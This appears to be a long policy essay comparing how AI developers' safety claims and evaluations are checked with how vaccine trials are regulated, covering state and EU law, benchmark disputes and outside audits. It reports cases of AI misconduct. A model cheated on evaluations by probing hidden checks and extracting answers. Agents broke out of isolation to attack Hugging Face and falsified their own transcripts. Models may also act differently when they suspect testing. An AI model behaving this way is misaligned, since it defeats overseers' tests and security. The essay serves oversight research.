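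Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when a model needs stronger protections. One threshold is AI doubling the pace of the company's research and development, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz pointed to an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argued that Anthropic could not be sure the true figure was below 2. His objection is fair, though weaker if part of the acceleration had causes other than AI. He could make it only because the confidence interval was public, whereas Pfizer's first press release did not include one.

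METR was the outside body best placed to settle the question, but its statement in the card was mostly about a higher bar, whether the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. METR thought this was unlikely. It had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, and in part of its statement it relayed what Anthropic had reported about the model's performance.

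The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, the company wrote that it had determined it met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This is consistent with the card, because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. Still, an official who read only the card would have missed an important decision that Anthropic disclosed to investors.

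### The legal position at the end of 2026

Laws can give officials better evidence by requiring developers to publish information or submit to an audit, or by letting officials inspect the evidence themselves. Most American laws so far require publication.

| Arrangement | Type | What officials can see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Duty to publish | The developer's summaries and incident reports |
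| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Duty to publish | The developer's framework and incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | Duty to be audited | Probably the auditor's conclusions, with the underlying evidence going to the auditor |
| California's SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Official status for evaluators | No new evidence unless a developer volunteers for an evaluation |
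| EU AI Act, Commission powers since 2 August 2026 | Power to inspect | Underlying evidence, if the Commission demands it |
| AISI's and CAISI's agreements | Voluntary | Underlying evidence from the institutes' own tests |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Whatever the companies or their auditors share |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Whatever the evaluators may pass on |

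### Duties to publish

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts convened at the request of California's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for companies to publish more about their models and for third-party evaluations to check safety claims. SB 53, which California enacted later in 2025, addresses publication much more than verification.

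The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, so some of the contents of a system card are now compulsory. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Officials therefore have some protection against lies, but they still receive the developer's account rather than the transcripts.

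A company can also face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. How strong that threat is depends on how much the framework promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise, and Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

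New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents to the state, in this case within 72 hours. Prompt reports would help officials react to an incident, but the developer still writes them.

States can get more evidence by suing AI developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The incidents included a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. In American lawsuits, each side can normally demand relevant internal records from the other, so California may obtain transcripts that it would never have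 received under SB 53. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

### Duties to be audited

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of how they assess catastrophic risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but that the law does not specify who approves them.

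Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Auditors who visit once a year can check whether a company follows its procedures, but the company may release and replace several models between visits.

California's SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", which must show the state their expertise, independence and methods. It does not require developers to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws may help officials tell competent evaluators from poor ones, but they do not give evaluators access to models.

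Connecticut offers companies an incentive instead. It has set up a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and a company that passes their assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether such organisations are useful.

Two proposals in Congress would put outside assessment of AI developers into federal law. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for twice-yearly audits, with CAISI as the main licensing body, but would override some state AI laws. Neither had become law by October. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government act only if an evaluation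 found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by December published an essay on what AI legislation should include.

How much officials would learn from these audits depends on what the auditors can see. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". An official who received only that evaluator's verdict would be relying on both the developer and the evaluator, without being able to check either.

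### Powers to inspect

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes Claude and GPT. It can require a developer to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. If that is not enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Developers that refuse, or that supply false or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

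Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the AI Office their safety frameworks. They must also submit a report on each of the riskiest models, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for many more samples.

Five transcripts are too few to check a figure like Anthropic's 3.1%, since a random five would probably contain no escapes. But they let an official see what the test was like and whether the scoring seems sensible. Random selection also prevents the developer from picking its best examples. A larger sample would let officials estimate the escape rate themselves.

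The Commission has now sent its first binding requests for information. Such requests can obtain underlying evidence if they ask for material such as transcripts, which would allow officials to check a result. A request for a company's procedures would produce more summaries. As with the EMA's right to request raw data, the value of this power will depend largely on whether the Commission uses it and has people with the time and skill to analyse what it receives.

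### Access by agreement

Government researchers in Britain and the United States test AI models because developers voluntarily give them access. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the predecessor of the US agency CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI has also tested models from both companies before release.

AISI and CAISI mostly produce their own data, whereas FDA staff re-analysed the vaccine companies' data. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported its own cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 5 alongside AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's staff can study every transcript from such a test, and their results can contradict the developer's. But running their own tests does not entitle them to the transcripts behind the developer's figures.

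The developer also sets many of the conditions of an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to information about models and demanded results very quickly. An institute given a few days may miss a problem it would have found in a month, and a developer that dislikes the findings can offer less access next time.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it also depends on companies' goodwill. Six technology companies signed it, including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These arrangements might improve decisions inside the companies, but an auditor that a company hires for its own board need not show its evidence to the government.

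### What METR could see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 shows how wide voluntary access can be, although METR is not a government body. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR described its access to internal data as "unprecedented", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or use its unreleased models.

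METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. An official who had only the public version would have received the more confident account.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the researchers could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They had kept the right to say that material was redacted and whether their findings depended on it, and they published a table of which important evidence they could and could not discuss. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section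 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same terms.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable case for keeping the details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from a government official bound to secrecy. Drug regulators routinely hold confidential data from rival companies.

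METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than a paid contractor. However, KSL notes that AI companies give it free access to their models, and it still needs their permission to do this kind of work.

### The embedded evaluators

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to a more permanent arrangement, in which it would accept outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluators are to have "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from this plan.

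An embedded evaluator who is present while staff design a test can see which versions they discard, how they score doubtful cases and whether they rerun a test after a bad result. A visitor would miss these choices, and they may not appear in the final transcripts, much as a vaccine trial's dataset does not show swabs that nobody took.

The arrangements are still taking shape. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice, and by December OpenAI had announced that it would allow what Mowshowitz called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions already exist over what the evaluators may publish. They also worry that evaluators who work inside a company, on its terms, will come to ask questions useful to its developers and neglect those that matter to the public.

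For officials, the most important term in an evaluator's agreement with an AI company is the one that determines whether the evaluator can report a concern to the government without the company's consent. The monitoring board of AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial reported a concern this way in 2021.

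## What has happened when outsiders checked AI developers' claims?

Outsiders have checked several developers' claims without any legal right to the evidence. In the best-documented cases, they often found that the number was accurate for one version of the model or one way of running the test, but that the headline didn't mention this. They did not find that a developer had invented a result.

### Running the test again

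In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a model called o3. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that it could score "over 25%" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which every model then available scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and published its result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The model scored about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana.

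The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a score of 10% on a benchmark of about 300 problems has a confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. The main explanation is that Epoch tested a different model. Chen's figure came from a version that used much more computing power for each answer, and he had mentioned "aggressive" settings on the livestream. Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said the company had since made the model cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. Epoch also used an updated set of problems. People remembered the 25% figure, although OpenAI's December results had also included a lower one that matched Epoch's.

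Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In December, ARC Prize and OpenAI announced that the preview model had scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released o3 did much worse when ARC Prize tested it. So the December scores showed what OpenAI could achieve at great expense, and were a poor guide to the product customers received four months later. Nobody outside OpenAI could have rerun the FrontierMath test in December, because the company had not released the model.

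Epoch AI was less independent of OpenAI than many people had assumed. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

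This arrangement gave critics good reason to distrust the 25% score, since a company that holds the answers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and the difference in computing power is enough to explain the gap. Epoch's agreement also left it free to publish scores for any model, and it published one that embarrassed its funder. The 50 withheld solutions are a better safeguard than a promise, because Epoch would have grounds for suspicion if a model did much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI held than on equally hard ones whose solutions it lacked.

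### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This later ARC Prize benchmark consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs.

ARC Prize ran the test itself, so nobody disputed the arithmetic. But it used two "harnesses", the software that passes information between a model and a game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

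| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the adapter shows how well a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

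OpenAI had a good argument for the second approach. In July, it had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look much weaker than it was. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Someone judging what Astra could do in practice would want the test to include tools that ordinary users have. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

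The 99.9% is misleading when compared with a score from the other harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admitted that it had done the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, both from the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

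The 99.9% was also the best of six adapter runs, though this hardly matters here because the lowest was 96.7%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's draft announcement had given the score as 98.6%, which Astra achieved at maximum effort. The company may have switched to the highest score before publishing.

Fortune found that other numbers in the post had changed after publication. On one test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal because the company always verified its results. That does not explain the changes made after publication, when readers were already using the scores to compare products.

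OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize foundation in its *GPT-6 Astra* launch post. He called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and said that it had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He was not quoted as saying that the 96% came from the adapter harness. On its own site, ARC Prize published the lower score and its costs, and wrote that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can. An official who read both pages would have formed a more cautious view than one who read only OpenAI's.

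### Auditing the test

Rerunning a test can't reveal that the test is broken. In 2026 OpenAI reported that many tasks in two SWE-bench coding benchmarks were faulty. Each task gives a model a description of a real software problem, and automated checks are then run on the model's solution. A task is faulty if, for instance, the checks require something the description never mentioned, so that a good solution fails.

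Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and 50 of them reject every correct solution. A model that solves the other 450 will score 90%, and every outsider who repeats the test will get the same misleading result. A score well above 90% would be even more worrying, because the model could reach it only by producing answers that match the faulty checks. It might have seen those answers during training or found a way to cheat. Someone has to read the tasks and the failed solutions to discover any of this.

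Outsiders usually do the auditing, but here OpenAI, a developer, audited the test. It was well placed to do so, since it had engineers and many of its own models' failed attempts to examine. It also had an interest in the outcome, because finding tasks faulty would excuse the models that failed them. Others therefore have reason to check the audit, and they can at least in part, because SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects and any competent programmer can examine a disputed one. FrontierMath is much harder for outsiders to audit, because Epoch can't share OpenAI's problems and answers without the company's written permission.

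Faulty benchmark tasks can cause harm beyond inaccurate scores. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, they found that OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which some tasks were impossible to complete as intended. ExploitGym's developers had included these tasks by mistake. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of them.

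### Reading the transcripts

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a measurement can depend on what evaluators find in the transcripts. METR wanted to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

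Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to discover the secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. An automated scorer would have recorded a success if the cheating worked. METR therefore had to decide how to count these attempts, and it published the result for each way of counting them (METR, 2026).

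| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Estimates that long are extrapolations, because the longest tasks take about a day. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating makes the problem worse, since METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

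Counting cheating as failure gives credit only for honest work, but it probably understates what Sol could do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. The horizon for honest work therefore probably lies between the two results, but they are too far apart for that range to be much help. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. A developer that published only one of them, without mentioning the cheating, could make Sol look either roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, or far ahead of every other model.

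OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk. With this access, METR could see that the time-horizon test had not produced a reliable result, but it needed other evidence to conclude how dangerous the model was.

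METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the developer's evidence, because OpenAI supplied those scores.

Sol had cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. This somewhat reassured METR that OpenAI would probably also detect something worse. By the same reasoning, a future model with a cleaner record might be more worrying, if training had only taught it to avoid detection. METR wrote that nobody can settle this with ordinary pre-release tests, because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

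### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, got some of that access a month later. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices to find out how the agents had behaved and why. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI released its own report the same day, which was 37 pages long compared with the outsiders' 91, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

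The researchers had planned to spend two days there. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method was likely to miss agents that had communicated with the attackers without obviously taking part. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader and simpler rule. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers wrote that the extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

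They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had records from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Few outside evaluators have been able to estimate what share of the evidence they saw.

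Their main conclusions were:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.
- The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.
- Agents had deliberately falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the researchers found were easy to spot.

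The last finding bears on whether transcripts can settle arguments. The researchers saw no sign of more ambitious tampering, but acknowledged that successful tampering might leave no trace.

The researchers also had far more material than three people could read in six days, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have. They checked what they could by hand, but had to rely on its judgement for much of the rest. I therefore trust the counts of agents and messages more than the accounts of the agents' motives.

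### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The investigation did not check most of what OpenAI told the public about the incident, because the company limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explained that OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the agreed period. As with AstraZeneca's choice of data cut-off in its US trial, the dates determined what the figures could show, though this time the outside investigators stated the dates prominently.

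The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another breach. Those are probably the subjects an official would most want answers on. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the main model involved, which the company said it had also barred its own staff from using. They had to ask OpenAI for data and trust its statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw nothing to contradict it.

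OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outsiders' work informed the company's own analysis and that OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. Because OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

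After the incident, METR called for a fuller investigation in which independent researchers would examine root causes, such as whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

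That criticism is fair about the scope, but it understates how much OpenAI allowed. The company shared over a thousand transcripts with outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, and gave them more data when they found the first batch inadequate. Without the visits, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account.

### When the outsiders agreed

External evaluators sometimes support the developer's conclusion, and how much this adds depends on what they examined. In the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported such agreement about AI research ability in a single sentence. It gave a little more detail in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and was improving at the expected rate, and that METR's testing was consistent with this.

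Saying that a result is "consistent with" a claim is weak support for it, because a test that is too easy, too short or too noisy to detect a dangerous ability will also be consistent with the claim that there isn't one. The GPT-5.6 Sol estimate, for example, had an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is consistent with almost anything. As with Anthropic's own biological tests, readers need to know what result would have changed the conclusion and whether the test could have produced it.

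METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is easier to assess because METR listed its evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* separates public sources from a confidential supplement, which included Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR also had its own time-horizon estimates for several Claude models, made independently of the review. An evaluator's own measurements can corroborate a developer's claim, but agreement based only on reading the developer's internal documents mainly shows that the public claim matches them.

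### Payment, vetoes and time

| Check | Who paid | Developer's control over publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on o3 | OpenAI had funded the benchmark | None over scores; OpenAI's permission needed to share problems | Result within days of the public release |
| ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra | Not stated in its post | None stated | Results ready by the launch |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR takes no fee but gets free access | OpenAI reviewed the post and could block conclusions based on non-public information | Not stated |
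| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the broad scope and terms | Six days on site |

The credits were for running OpenAI's own models, so they were useful only for the investigation. Nobody could have analysed the transcripts in that time without them. The limits on publication seem more important. In the Sol evaluation, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it had changed no conclusions because of that check. But it warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing some of its views on risk.

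OpenAI limited the researchers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face report. Their private version had over 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

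A developer can influence a report even without a formal veto. METR admitted that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, its researchers had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The same worry presumably affects other evaluators who need a company's permission to do their work.

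Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways to get round a model's safeguards, and supervising a visit takes up staff time. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can mostly manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and secure reading rooms.

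They found that evaluators typically had only days and usually "black-box" access, meaning they could question a model and read its output but not examine its internal workings. The company Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR's 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 were a rare exception. A hurried evaluator may miss problems. It may also report a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have, because there is no time to fix a faulty test and run it again.

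In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits follow standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and that any financial ties be disclosed. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

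## How far does the comparison between vaccines and AI hold?

The comparison works well for the companies' incentives, but less well for the tests and the products. The largest difference between the two fields is that Pfizer needed the FDA's permission to sell its vaccine, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission to study the Hugging Face attack.

In both fields the developer runs the main tests, sees the results first, decides how to announce them and benefits if they are good. Moderna announced a share sale on the day it released its early antibody results, and Anthropic was preparing its own share sale when it released Mythos 5.2. So it is unsurprising that both kinds of company tend to publish accurate numbers but leave out context that would make those numbers less impressive.

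### The power to refuse

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's system "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need its approval. They also test more than they otherwise would, because the agency's standard is probably higher than their own. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so they have good reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will review their next one.

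A drug company that withholds datasets from the FDA delays its own product, whereas an AI developer that withholds transcripts from an evaluator can usually release its model anyway. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that fines do not create the same pressure, because rich technology companies can budget for them. This argument is convincing for California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but less so for the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

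The US government has blocked a model without a licensing law. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not enforce this rule, so it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. The government published no expert evaluation to justify the decision. Officials evidently have some power to block models, but they lack a procedure like the FDA's for deciding when to use it.

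### Plans, endpoints and control groups

Pfizer set its definition of a case in advance, and during the trial it could not see how cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups. An AI developer can usually see every score as it arrives and then change the prompt, the software around the model or the model itself.

This means luck can affect a published score a lot, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If its developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best score, that score will typically be about 67%. If the tasks measure a dangerous ability and the developer publishes the lowest score, it will typically be about 52%. A plan that fixes the number of runs and requires the developer to report them all would prevent this.

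Choosing an endpoint is a harder problem. Vaccine trials count cases of the illness that people want to avoid, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic by waiting for one. Testers have to measure something related, such as how feasible a biological plan seems after experts have used the model. These scores are indirect evidence, like antibody levels in a vaccine trial. Researchers can check antibody levels against who later falls ill, but catastrophic AI risks have produced no cases to check the scores against.

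Drug regulators also have a good idea of what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which doctors have studied for decades and know how to measure. But AI might cause harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to banks' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The vaccine trials had a milder form of this problem. They missed myocarditis, but doctors knew how to diagnose it when it appeared.

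Some AI tests could have a control group. Researchers could randomly assign half of the volunteers to use a model and the other half to use only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do at a task. This would measure how much the model helps people, but not what it might do on its own.

### A product that changes

Regulators checked that each batch of Pfizer's vaccine would closely match the doses in the trial. An AI developer, by contrast, can change how a product behaves by altering its instructions, filters or tools, without retraining the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors may also examine a company's best-behaved product while staff use a riskier version internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw it when those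 conditions change.

Customers can alter a model too, for instance by training it further on their own data. A regulator would have to decide how much change makes it a new product, which is much easier to decide for a molecule.

AI models also differ from vaccines in that they might behave better because they are being tested. Trial participants can do this too, which is one reason to blind them. Evaluators would like to blind AI models by making tests look like ordinary work, but suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators with full access to a model's internal workings could look there for signs of honesty or lying. That might help when the model's visible behaviour is unreliable evidence.

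### Where AI is easier to check

Nobody is likely to repeat Pfizer's trial, which needed 44,000 volunteers and a spreading virus. Giving people a placebo would also be hard to justify now that a vaccine is available. But outsiders can rerun many AI tests within days of a model's release, as Epoch AI did with o3. Several groups can also test the same model in different ways, which might expose a mistake they would all miss if they analysed the developer's data.

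This advantage is real but limited. The public version of a model has safeguards that can hide what it could do without them. Charnock and colleagues add that developers limit how often outsiders can query a model, which may leave too few results for a reliable estimate. A rerun on the public version also comes after release, so it can correct an exaggerated maths score but may be too late to prevent harm.

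### What examiners would see

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. The last column of the table compares what evaluators would learn about the developer's own tests with the layers of vaccine evidence. Charnock and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is only approximate.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests | Vaccine equivalent |
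|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Brief statements about the results | Press release |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data and train the model further | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Clinical study report |
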